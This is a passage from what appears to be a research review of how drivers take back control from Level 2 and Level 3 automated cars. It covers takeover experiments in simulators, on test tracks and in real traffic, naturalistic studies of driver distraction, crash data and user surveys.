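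The researchers also tested two kinds of help. In one test, half the drivers were told first to check for hazards and then to take control. In the emergency, 36% of them checked each side mirror. Of the drivers told only to take control, about 4% checked the left mirror and none checked the right. The extra checks did not clearly improve the drivers' steering afterwards. In the other test, half the drivers had a display showing whether the car's sensors were working, and in the emergency they looked up and had a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner than the rest.

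Practice helps with the kind of handover that drivers have practised. The Nottingham drivers' growing confidence was reasonable, because the car had warned them every time, including in bad weather, and they had coped. Hua and colleagues also report that experience with Level 3 systems raises trust, and they count this in favour of hands-on training. But drivers who go through five announced handovers learn to rely on the announcement. The Nottingham drivers had less and less reason to look up, and nothing in their week showed them what the car would do if it failed to detect a problem.

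### Watching an obstacle and hitting it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested what drivers do when a car that has driven well for half an hour does not react to something in the road. Their 106 participants, all Volvo employees, rode in a Volvo on a test track in Sweden. The car was a "Wizard-of-Oz" vehicle, which seemed to drive itself but depended on a safety driver hidden in the back seat. The experiment concerned supervised driving, as at Level 2, and the researchers told everyone to watch the road and step in when necessary.

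The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes the vehicle in front swerved and revealed either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds away. Drivers could have seen the object briefly about eight seconds earlier, as they came over a crest. In the first of three experiments the test car avoided the obstacle by itself. In the other two it neither braked nor gave a warning, so the crash figures come from the 76 drivers in those two.

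| Drivers | Preparation | Had to keep hands on the wheel | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Written instructions | No | Bag |
| 15 | Classroom training | No | Bag |
| 15 | Classroom training | No | Car |
| 15 | Classroom training | Yes | Bag |
| 15 | Classroom training | Yes | Car |

The training described the system's limits, including that it might not react to objects in the lane. All 76 drivers got a message on the instrument panel if they looked away for too long or too often, then stronger warnings if they ignored it. Those who had to hold the wheel got another message after five seconds with their hands off it, and a sound after ten.

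The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands where they had been told to keep them. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. With a sample of this size, the true rate for such drivers could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. The crash rate was similar for the bag and the car. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos and found that holding the wheel made no difference to how soon drivers responded. Some of those who crashed never touched the wheel.

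Victor and colleagues explain that the drivers crashed because they saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. This fits the account of driving in *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017), in which the brain constantly predicts what will come next and works to reduce its errors. A driver who predicts that the car will brake has no error to correct until the car fails to brake, and by then it may be too late. Stopping from 70 km/h takes about 24 metres with firm braking at 8 m/s², so a driver 60 metres from the obstacle had just under two seconds to react.

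The interviews give this explanation some support. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, despite what the researchers had told them. But 74% of those who avoided the obstacle had also expected the car to act or had been unsure, so they differed from the drivers who crashed in noticing in time that it wouldn't. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust, but they gave that rating after hitting the inflatable car and may well have been looking for a way to explain the crash. Better evidence comes from the half hour before the obstacle appeared, when 70% of those who later crashed were already looking at the road less than they should.

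None of the 76 drivers faced the obstacle while driving manually, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have hit it without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compares manual driving with supervised automation in a simulator. Drivers responded later to hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out, and left less time before a collision, when they were supervising the automation than when they were driving. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed.

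### A silent failure while the driver reads

DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes an experiment with people who, unlike those drivers, were not looking at the road. DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, and the Technical University of Dresden took 49 people on a 40-minute drive at a test track. They believed that the car was driving itself at Level 3, but a safety driver in the passenger seat was steering it with a joystick behind a partition. The participants read, answered emails or used whatever else they had chosen to bring.

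After several uneventful laps, the car prompted the drivers to take over, either for no apparent reason or with a message that a sensor had failed. On average, they had their hands on the wheel and were ready after 5.1 seconds. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without giving a warning. Nobody took over safely and in time. Six people acted a little late but stopped the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 acted too late or not at all. Their heart rates barely changed, because most had not realised that anything dangerous was happening.

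Unlike the Nottingham drivers, the DEKRA drivers grew more watchful after a problem. The share of time they spent watching the road and the car's displays rose from about 35% to around 44% after the first takeover request and to 54% after the silent failure, and their trust in the system fell. The results may differ because the Nottingham emergency gave drivers evidence that the car would warn them, while the DEKRA drivers had found out that it might not. However, DEKRA followed its drivers for only minutes, and their increased watchfulness after the first request did not save them from the drift.

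### Why the machine has to know its limits

Carmakers can fairly answer that a Level 3 user must respond to obvious faults without a request but is not responsible for catching a slow drift. The Braunschweig experiments rested on the same premise. The researchers tested only takeovers that the system could plan for, reasoning that a Level 3 car must deal with sudden events itself, and they told participants that a request would always come. On this view, the DEKRA experiment shows what happens when a car does not issue the request its user relied on, and the remedy is a car that reliably detects its own limits.

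This is the right design principle, and it is more honest than relying on a driver who is reading to notice that the car is drifting. But it leaves a Level 3 system with almost no human protection against silent failure. Level 2 drivers provide some protection, though it is poor. In the Swedish experiment, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle, while at least 40 of DEKRA's 49 drivers failed to deal with the drift. If those shares held generally, a Level 3 system that failed silently about a third as often as a Level 2 system would cause the same number of accidents per hour. That ratio is only an illustration, because a bag three seconds ahead is harder to avoid than a gradual drift but much easier to notice.

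German law complicates the carmakers' answer. Thomas Wagner, a traffic psychologist at DEKRA, points out that it requires drivers to take over when circumstances endanger traffic or the system is faulty. Users are allowed to read, but they must also respond to a dangerous fault without a request, which none of DEKRA's 49 participants managed to do in time.

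## Level 3 trials on real roads

Simulators and test tracks leave out the unpredictable behaviour of other road users, so some researchers have tested takeovers in ordinary traffic. Because a mistake there could injure someone, they cannot stage a silent failure like the drift in DEKRA's experiment and mostly test routine takeover requests instead.

### A hidden driver in place of the machine

Most of these trials use a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, as the Swedish test-track experiment did. In the Volvo that researchers used in Gothenburg, the participant sat in the normal driver's seat, and a second steering wheel and set of pedals were in the middle of the back seat. When the participant pressed two buttons to switch on the "automation", a driver in the back, the wizard, took over. When the car requested a takeover, the participant pressed the buttons again and regained control.

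*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) explains that researchers used this method because no reliable automated cars were on sale. The method also lets them choose when each takeover request comes and test systems that nobody can build yet.

The wizard imitates an automated system imperfectly. *Do you trust me?*, a study of automated evasive manoeuvres, notes that a human has difficulty positioning a car as precisely and repeatably as a machine. In that study, adaptive cruise control managed the car's speed, so the wizard only had to steer. A bigger limitation is that the wizard understands the traffic and will not misread a lane marking as a camera might. These trials can therefore show how people respond to takeover requests, but not how often a real system would fail to make one.

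### Eight driving assessors in Dutch traffic jams

Bazilinskyy and colleagues recruited people who train driving examiners at the CBR, the Dutch licensing authority, to find out what a driving test for Level 3 should assess. Ten took part in November 2024, but the analysis covers eight because the sound recordings of the other two failed.

The assessors sat in the back of a Renault Espace at a dummy driving position. A television showed the view through the windscreen, two small screens replaced the door mirrors, and the steering wheel copied the movements of the real one. A professional driver drove throughout, sitting in front behind a partition. When traffic slowed to 60 km/h, a tablet showed that the system was available. The assessors could switch it on with two buttons and were then free to look away. The researchers asked them to say aloud what they were noticing and thinking.

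An experimenter beside the assessor triggered the takeover requests from a hidden keyboard. If the gap to the car ahead grew beyond five seconds, the screen turned red for an urgent request. Road works, motorcycles, oddly shaped vehicles and erratic drivers could prompt either an urgent request or a non-urgent orange one. Tunnels prompted an orange request that turned red if the assessor did not respond. Some requests came at random.

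The drives averaged 73 minutes. The assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take over, or about one every seven minutes. They also took over 43 times without a request.

A large language model, Gemini 3 Pro, sorted the transcripts into five themes:

1. On a request, the assessors wanted to check all around the car at once. One looked in the mirrors in case he had to brake with somebody close behind.
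2. They wanted to know the reason. One had to take over in a queue that was still moving below 60 km/h and could not see why. Another wondered what he was doing wrong.
3. They took over unprompted to keep traffic moving, for example when the car left a large gap that might annoy other drivers.
4. They went on supervising while the system was on.
5. They needed to be sure which mode the car was in. One pressed the buttons too soon, while the screen was still changing, and thought the system had not reacted.

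The fourth and most surprising theme is that the assessors kept watching the road, as Level 2 drivers must, even though they were allowed to stop. They had only a few lapses, such as a glance at a phone. One assessor put their vigilance down to professional habit, and another said ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less.

The experiment also encouraged the assessors to watch the traffic. It is hard to give a running commentary on traffic while reading, and frequent requests leave little time to get absorbed in anything else. The assessors also knew that they were in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle. Pressing the buttons only changed the display, so the study did not measure how well they would have steered. Other language models found similar themes in the transcripts, but they all received the same prompt, which asked for "human requirements during transitions of control".

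The study aimed to describe what a careful takeover involves, and eight experts are enough for that. Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that examiners check whether candidates look all around, search for the reason for a takeover request, step in when the system disrupts traffic, and confirm which mode they are in. Unexplained requests confused the assessors, and ordinary drivers are unlikely to find them any clearer. The group was too small to show how common any behaviour is. The study also covered only a single outing, so it cannot show whether even experts would still be watching after a month of commuting.

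The proposed standard also fits awkwardly with Level 3, because candidates would show competence by continuing to supervise, which Level 3 does not require. Bazilinskyy and colleagues reply that pilots must master manual flight before they train on advanced autopilots, so drivers should show that they can supervise before they are allowed to look away. This seems reasonable as a test of skill. However, they acknowledge that a Dutch driving test lasts only about 30 minutes, which is too short to assess whether someone stays attentive through a long, monotonous drive.

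### Where drivers look after a request

Volunteers in Gothenburg used their freedom much more. Two European Union research projects on automated driving, L3Pilot and Hi-Drive, funded this work. The cars were Volvos, and the 30 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on developing automated driving.

Each participant drove two laps of a 30-kilometre route with speed limits of 70 or 80 km/h. Four stretches of automated driving, lasting four to six minutes each, ended in a takeover request. Participants could bring a phone or a magazine. The researchers describe such systems as close to Level 4 because the car was supposed to handle everything until the driver switched it off. Like Level 3 users, however, the participants could look away but had to take over on request.

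In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) checked the video at intervals of a tenth of a second to see where each driver was looking.

| | Share of gaze on the road ahead |
|---|---|
| Driving manually | 75% |
| Last 30 seconds of automated driving | 41% |
| One second after the request | 8% |
| First 6 seconds after the request | 34% |
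| 15 to 30 seconds after the request | 71% |

During automated driving, 7% of glances away from the road lasted more than 20 seconds. The longest lasted about five minutes, compared with 3.6 seconds in manual driving.

The takeover request consisted of a sound, a message on the instrument panel behind the steering wheel, and a bar that shrank over six seconds. Drivers at first responded by looking away from the road to read the panel. After three-quarters of the requests, they looked at the panel at least twice in those six seconds. Many simulator studies record only when a driver first looks up, so they miss any later glances back down.

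After taking over, drivers needed about 15 seconds to look at the road as much as they did in manual driving. A car at 80 km/h covers 333 metres in that time. The researchers chose the 15-second boundary by inspecting a graph, so it is approximate. Their measure also counts a look in the mirror as a look away from the road, although a driver who has just taken over ought to check the mirrors. The low attention to the road in the first few seconds is more worrying, because most of the glances away from it went to the instrument panel.

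*Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023), a second analysis of the same drives, describes a takeover as a sequence of actions. After 72% of requests, drivers looked at the instrument panel before they put their hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator and switched off the automation. The order and timing of these actions varied. Drivers who were looking at a phone or something similar when the request came were generally slower at every step, but everyone switched off the automation within ten seconds. Pipkorn adds that 5% did so without first looking at the road ahead.

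### Getting used to takeovers

The Gothenburg drivers showed no clear change in where they looked over four takeover requests within an hour, but longer or repeated use seems to make takeovers faster. In *Repeated conditionally automated driving on the road* (2023), Dillmann, Den Hartigh and colleagues had 21 people ride in a Wizard-of-Oz car on a German commuter motorway for 50 minutes on each of three consecutive days. The participants' responses to non-urgent requests became faster over the three rides.

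Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023), in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, found the same among 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco. Automation had a close to negligible effect on their manual driving after takeovers, which supports the case for Level 3 in congested traffic. These drivers had no previous experience or training, and Pipkorn suggests that this is why they were much slower to take over than the Gothenburg drivers, who had practised. Carmakers could therefore speed up first takeovers by having buyers practise them before using the system in traffic.

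As the San Francisco drivers gained experience, most also began to do other things during automated driving. The Nottingham commuters changed similarly over their week in the simulator. Practice may therefore make people quicker at taking control but less aware of the traffic around them. Rydström and colleagues could not tell how the other activities affected the takeovers.

### Several modes in one car

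In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) studied mode confusion in a car with several levels of automation. They observed 16 people from outside the car industry who drove a Volvo near Gothenburg for about 45 minutes, switching between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. A human "wizard" simulated the Level 3 system. The researchers had explained both automated systems to the participants beforehand.

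| Error or misunderstanding | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Trying to switch on Level 3 where it was not available | 19 |
| Keeping hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 |
| Taking hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 |
| Switching off Level 2 by accident | 6 |
| Not knowing the mode after a takeover request | 3 |

Five people let go of the wheel in Level 2, which is more serious than holding it in Level 3, a harmless error that may only show caution. Some may have mistaken Level 2 for Level 3, but Kim and colleagues point out that others may have been testing the car or have misunderstood the instructions. In two of the 11 cases, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel. Drivers may also have trusted Level 2 more because they had come to trust Level 3. The study had no comparison group with Level 2 alone, so it cannot show how many of these errors came from adding Level 3. Kim and colleagues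 cite a 2018 study by Feldhütter and colleagues that made this comparison and found more mode errors when drivers switched between the two levels.

All three cases of confusion after a takeover request occurred at the driver's first request. Two of these drivers had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and expected the car to return to it, but it switched to manual driving. UN Regulation 157 requires the same switch, but this makes the driver's role clear only to someone who knows the rule. A driver who wrongly expects Level 2 may wait for the car to steer after it has stopped doing so. *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (Kim, 2024) reports an online survey in which drivers had no dominant expectation of which mode follows when they intervene. Better displays may help, but a driver who misunderstands the order of the modes could still misread them.

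### How the road compares with the laboratory

Drivers seem to respond faster on the road than in simulators, a result Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite from *Transition to Manual: comparing simulator with on-road control transitions* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017). Similarly, none of the roughly 120 takeovers in Gothenburg lasted longer than ten seconds, while an estimated 6% to 9% of takeovers after a phone game did in the British simulator study. Part of this gap is probably due to the instructions, since the British participants were told to take over when they felt ready, whereas those in Gothenburg watched a bar run down.

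As in small simulator experiments, observing no late takeovers does not rule them out. If 2.5% of takeovers were late and each were independent, the chance of seeing none in 120 would still be about 5% (0.975¹²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The takeovers also came from only 30 people. If nearly 10% of all drivers were prone to late takeovers, a sample of 30 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

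The road and simulator results agree more closely on attention. The drivers in Leeds whose automation switched off while they were looking away also needed 15 to 20 seconds before they were looking at the road more than 70% of the time. Since the two studies used different cars, displays and routes, the simulator is unlikely to have caused this slow return of attention.

Findings differ most on emergencies. As part of the L3Pilot and Hi-Drive work, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving*, repeated the Swedish test-track scenario in which 21 of 76 supervising drivers had hit an obstacle. No driver hit it when the car requested a takeover 9 or 18 seconds before the collision point, while the vehicle ahead still hid the obstacle. In a related track experiment, 17 drivers steered through simulated road works after 4.5 or 14 minutes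 of automation about as well as after manual driving, but four needed a second attempt to switch the automation off after the longer period.

These results are some of the best evidence in favour of Level 3. Pipkorn argues that many simulator experiments make automation look worse than it is because the takeover request and the obstacle appear together. The driver must then put down the phone and find the wheel in the few seconds when a manual driver is already braking. An earlier request gives drivers time to get ready before the obstacle appears. But her experiments also gave drivers more time overall than the usual seven seconds, so they cannot show how much of the benefit came from the order of events. The results also depend on a system that recognises the problem early enough.

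A wizard or researcher was present in nearly all of these trials, which may have affected the results in either direction. The Gothenburg drivers could see the wizard's head and shoulders and believed this person would step in if the automation failed, so they may have felt safer looking away for minutes at a time. They did their manual comparison drives alone, so having company could explain part of the difference in gaze. But a passenger taking notes may discourage people from dozing off or ignoring a chime. Bazilinskyy and colleagues recommend follow-up studies in Level 3 cars that are on sale, over longer periods and outside an experiment.

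## Everyday use of systems that drivers must supervise

Few people own a Level 3 car, and Hua and colleagues note that nobody has yet thoroughly evaluated owners' experiences with these cars. Nearly everything known about how people behave with automation over weeks or months therefore comes from Level 2 cars, whose drivers must watch the road throughout.

The main source of evidence on everyday use is the naturalistic study, which records people on their ordinary trips, in their own car or one lent by researchers. Nobody sits beside the driver or decides when the car will need help. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) filmed the driver's face, the driver's seat, the central screen and the road ahead, and logged the car's position and electronic signals. Trained annotators went through the video frame by frame, noting where the driver looked, how many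 hands were on the wheel and what else the driver was doing. Video cannot show whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it. Darkness and sunglasses also hid many drivers' eyes, so the annotators could not code glances for about a third of the events.

### Distraction over a month

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 people in the Boston area who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep hold of the wheel. Dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups, one for each version. They measured the share of time on motorway-type roads that drivers spent eating, grooming, handling a phone or operating the car's controls and screens.

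| Group | Weeks 1–2, driving by hand | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving by hand | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers in Groups A and B engaged in secondary tasks less with Pilot Assist than without it, but after two weeks they did so more. This pattern is consistent with growing trust. Drivers in Group C were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They drove more on motorways, and their training had stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups had heard more about its limits, so the software may have contributed little to their distraction.

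The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) presents the result as more distraction with Pilot Assist in all three groups, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction. Two of the table's six comparisons between Pilot Assist and driving by hand were statistically significant, which were group C's in the first two weeks and group B's in the last two.

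According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the likelihood that drivers would seem disengaged while using Pilot Assist more than doubled over a month. This widely reported finding is based on an earlier version of group A's data, so it's not a separate confirmation.

Other researchers have seen similar behaviour in other cars. Gaspar and Carney (2019) filmed ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week. Reagan and colleagues count this study among several in which drivers using partial automation spent more time looking down or inside the car, or kept less control of the wheel.

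The largest study found otherwise. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* followed 120 drivers for four weeks each and recorded 70,384 miles with both steering and speed automated, compared with roughly 2,000 miles of Pilot Assist in the Volvo study. Drivers did other things at the wheel, but how much they did so was unrelated to whether the automation was on, and they seemed to be supervising it actively. The study is older and involved different systems and drivers, which may explain the disagreement. Level 2 automation clearly allows drivers to become more distracted, and some groups do, but it doesn't have that effect on everyone.

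### Learning how long the car will wait

Most Level 2 cars remind inattentive drivers to return to their task. Mueller and colleagues studied these reminders over time with 14 people who had never driven with partial automation. Each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they covered 12,161 miles with the Autopilot system on.

At that time Autopilot monitored attention only by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still didn't turn the wheel, it added sounds, and finally it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

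The drivers triggered 3,858 reminders, of which 72 went beyond the silent first stage and 16 ended in a lockout. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated ones fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned to let the first reminder come and then stop it before the noise began. In the seconds around these reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. After a reminder stopped, they let go of the wheel about a second sooner than in the first week.

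A reminder doesn't prove that the driver was inattentive, because in about half of the first-stage cases the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. The annotators coded only the ten seconds before and after each reminder, so the study can't show how attention changed over whole trips. But it does show that drivers adapted to the car's requirement that they nudge the wheel, and some did so with a knee.

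One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, and two of them did so within two seconds at least once. The worst behaviour came from a few drivers, as with the slow takeovers in the British simulator study, so an average over all 14 drivers does not show it.

### Taking control back without a request

Drivers of General Motors' Super Cruise may take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways, but a camera checks that they are watching the road. In 2021 Pnina Gershon and colleagues at MIT reported on 14 people who each drove a Cadillac with this system for a month. Dalgaard (2021), in *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation*, says the results surprised even researchers. Drivers initiated nearly all of the 5,343 changes of control, which included changes between driving by hand and simpler cruise control, and the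 system handed the car back to the driver in fewer than 1% of them.

Gershon and colleagues later examined 265 occasions on which Super Cruise itself disengaged, which happened about once every 21 miles of use. In most of them, the system stopped steering but kept controlling the car's speed. Drivers took 2.4 seconds to resume steering if their hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds if a hand was already on it. Although drivers now had to steer, the share of their gaze on the road fell from 80% before the disengagement to 69% in the ten seconds after it, while the share on the instrument panel rose from 6% to 24%. The Gothenburg drivers, who had been free to look away, also looked at the panel first.

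Another MIT study, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, recorded 16 Tesla owners, all experienced Autopilot users, in free-flowing motorway traffic. Immediately after they switched Autopilot on, hands-free driving rose by 32%, and they looked down and at the central screen more often. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* used data from 290 occasions when drivers switched the system off to simulate where they look. Safety analysts can use the simulation as a reference.

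The newest and largest collection covers what the car does just before and after a takeover. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) gathered 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, each with road video from ten seconds before the system switched off to ten seconds after. The recordings came from openpilot, which was driving in about a third of the clips and only logging what the car's factory system did in the rest. The main analysis covers the 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was following the lane or another car, and excludes turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights.

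They measured danger by time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the gap was still closing when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them the time to collision reached a lower point in the next five seconds than in the five seconds before. A short calculation shows why braking does not help at once. If the gap is s, the closing speed is c and the driver brakes harder than the car ahead by b, time to collision starts to rise only when

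b > c²/s

When a gap of 30 metres is closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is three seconds, and it keeps falling until the driver brakes at more than 3.3 m/s². When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system had switched off.

The drivers did not necessarily do worse than the automation would have. Wang and Zhou selected cases in which a conflict was already developing, and nobody knows how the car would have handled it alone. Some evidence suggests that drivers had good reason to step in. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to the way people brake after taking over, then applied it to the moments before they took over. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster, relative to the gap, than a human driver would have allowed according to the model, although adding this measure improved the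 predictions only slightly.

Among 749 of the most dangerous cases, 323 involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those, the video clearly showed the vehicle, but the car's recorded signals omitted it, showed it late or were inconsistent with the video. Wang and Zhou could not tell whether a sensor was at fault. To a user, such a case would look much like a silent failure, and the driver noticed and dealt with it without being asked. A Level 3 system would have to catch these cases itself. The cameras filmed only the road, so the clips do not show how attentive the drivers were. People who install openpilot are also probably keener on the technology than most.

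### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Distraction matters mainly if it leads to crashes, and partial automation might prevent enough crashes to offset any that distraction causes. Cicchino (2024) tested this in *Convenience or safety system?*, using police reports from 17 American states to compare cars of the same models with and without partial automation.

Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than those without any such features, and Rogues with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer (IIHS, 2024). But the advantage of the cars with ProPILOT Assist was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would seldom have the system on, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible. Cicchino found that the differences were greatest in the dark, and that cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good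 headlights. BMW's system showed no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

Insurance claims show the same pattern. Automatic emergency braking and forward collision warnings reduced claims for damage to other vehicles by 8% on the Nissans and 13% on the BMWs, but partial automation didn't reduce them further. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) finds that emergency features on Mazdas have kept improving, so a benefit can be detected in insurance data where one exists. However, the claims records don't include the type of road, and neither they nor the police reports show whether the automation was on. The Nissans and BMWs were also from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better.

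Carmakers' own figures look more favourable but rarely compare driving under similar conditions. Drivers use partial automation mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Cicchino cites a 2024 analysis by Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for this and found a smaller gap between driving with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported. Slides from a 2022 industry meeting, published by NHTSA, record no automatic crash notifications in 1.7 million miles with Super Cruise on, but also none in the motorway driving used for comparison, so they don't show that Super Cruise reduced crashes.

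The evidence therefore gives no good reason to call partial automation a safety feature. It also does not show that the distraction seen on video has raised the overall number of crashes. The benefits and harms may roughly cancel out, or both may be too small to detect in these data.

Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 and higher automation to NHTSA. These reports are useful for finding individual cases, but they don't include the miles driven with a system on, so they aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. Reporting is also uneven, because a company whose cars transmit data after a crash will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had these problems even with Level 4 cars, which have far fewer operators to track. They had to get mileage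 from other sources, and they attribute much of the difficulty of comparing these cars with human drivers to differences in reporting requirements and practices.

### No reported Level 3 crashes, and few miles

The Level 3 record is short. Hua and colleagues found no crash involving the Mercedes-Benz or BMW system in the American reports up to 13 June 2025. This is no evidence about the safety of the BMW system, because the company sold it only in Germany. Mercedes-Benz offered Drive Pilot on two expensive models, in California and Nevada, for heavy motorway traffic at up to 40 mph (64 km/h).

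How much a record of zero proves depends on the miles behind it, and Hua and colleagues give no mileage. If crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is

P(0) = e^(−rm)

Ordinary driving has 0.2 police-reported crashes per 100,000 miles, or one every 500,000 miles, according to the slides on NHTSA's site. If 1,000 owners each drove 500 miles in traffic jams with the system on, they would cover 500,000 miles in total. Over that distance, a system as safe as ordinary driving would have a 37% chance of no such crashes, and a system with twice the crash rate would have a 14% chance. It would take about 1.5 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that the system was no worse than ordinary driving.

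Even then the average would be a poor standard, because it covers all roads and speeds. Crashes in a motorway jam are mostly slow collisions that the police may never record. A clean record at 40 mph also includes no handovers at 130 km/h, which worry critics most. It would be unfair to Mercedes-Benz to ignore the record, but it is mild evidence that nothing has gone badly wrong in traffic jams and can support little more than that.

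### What users believe and intend

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 604 Americans who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems. Users of all three said they were more likely to do other things while driving with the system on than without it. The three groups differed widely on whether they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, according to Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022).

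| System | Comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|
| Super Cruise (General Motors) | 53% |
| Autopilot (Tesla) | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) | 12% |

The researchers suspected names and advertising. Streetsblog California (2022) quotes their view that "Autopilot" implies more than the system can do, while "ProPILOT Assist" suggests help for a driver. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. The name can't be the whole explanation, since Super Cruise scored highest even though its name implies less than "Autopilot" does. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, so its users may have been generalising from that. Buyers also choose their cars, and those who want a self-driving car may prefer a Cadillac or a Tesla to a Nissan. Unlike this survey, an experiment that gave the same system different names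 could separate these causes.

Some misuse is deliberate. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman describes an apparent trend of people buying advanced Level 2 cars to drive themselves home drunk, some perhaps sincerely believing this is safer. For Level 3, the only evidence is what people say they would do and a few observations from experiments. In Wörle and Metz's simulator study, some participants said they would sleep. Hua and colleagues cite a 2021 study that put the rate of sleeping during Level 3 driving at 3.38% and a 2024 study in which two participants changed their seating position while the system was on.

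Hua and colleagues distinguish intentional misuse from misuse caused by a poor display or a misunderstanding. Clearer instructions may help a driver who thinks that sleeping is allowed, but they will do little for one who knows the rule and expects the car to wake them in time.

### From Level 2 habits to Level 3

Critics of Level 3 argue from these findings that if people eat, text and let go of the wheel when the rules forbid it, they will go further when the rules permit most of it. Defenders think the same findings support Level 3. They argue that Level 2 fails because drivers must watch constantly, which people can't do, and that Level 3 removes this requirement.

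Much of the strength of the defenders' argument comes from Koopman's account of Level 2, though he doesn't write in support of Level 3. He imagines a car that has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs and argues that no supervisor will be ready to brake when it drives through the thousandth, even if told to pay attention. On that view, a driver who looks away from a reliable Level 2 system is behaving normally, and the fault lies in a design that requires constant attention. Level 3 instead makes the system responsible for stopping at the sign.

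This is a good answer to the findings on distraction. A Level 3 user who reads for ten minutes has broken no rule, and the road is still watched as long as the system is monitoring it properly. The Volvo percentages therefore can't be used to estimate Level 3 risk. But the same answer makes the clips collected by Wang and Zhou more troubling. They show drivers intervening without being prompted. Level 3 gives up those interventions, so the system must decide correctly every time one would have been necessary.

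The Tesla findings apply better to Level 3, which also relies on warnings and on checks that the user is there. Autopilot drivers learned within weeks how long they could leave a reminder unanswered. A Level 3 user who learns that the car allows ten seconds to respond may finish a message before looking up, just as the Nottingham commuters came to take their time with a 60-second notice. The user would still respond within the limit, but would spend fewer of those seconds looking at the traffic. However, escalated warnings became rarer among the Tesla drivers, so experienced Level 3 users may also leave fewer requests unanswered.

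Drivers can also carry habits from Level 3 back to Level 2. Hua and colleagues report that BMW was the first carmaker to win approval for both in one car. A driver of this car may watch a film in a jam at 50 km/h, then switch to Level 2 when the road clears and have to supervise at twice the speed. Even if the Level 3 system performed perfectly, the driver could form a habit that is dangerous ten minutes later, and any resulting crash would be counted under Level 2.

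## What crash investigations found about human fallback

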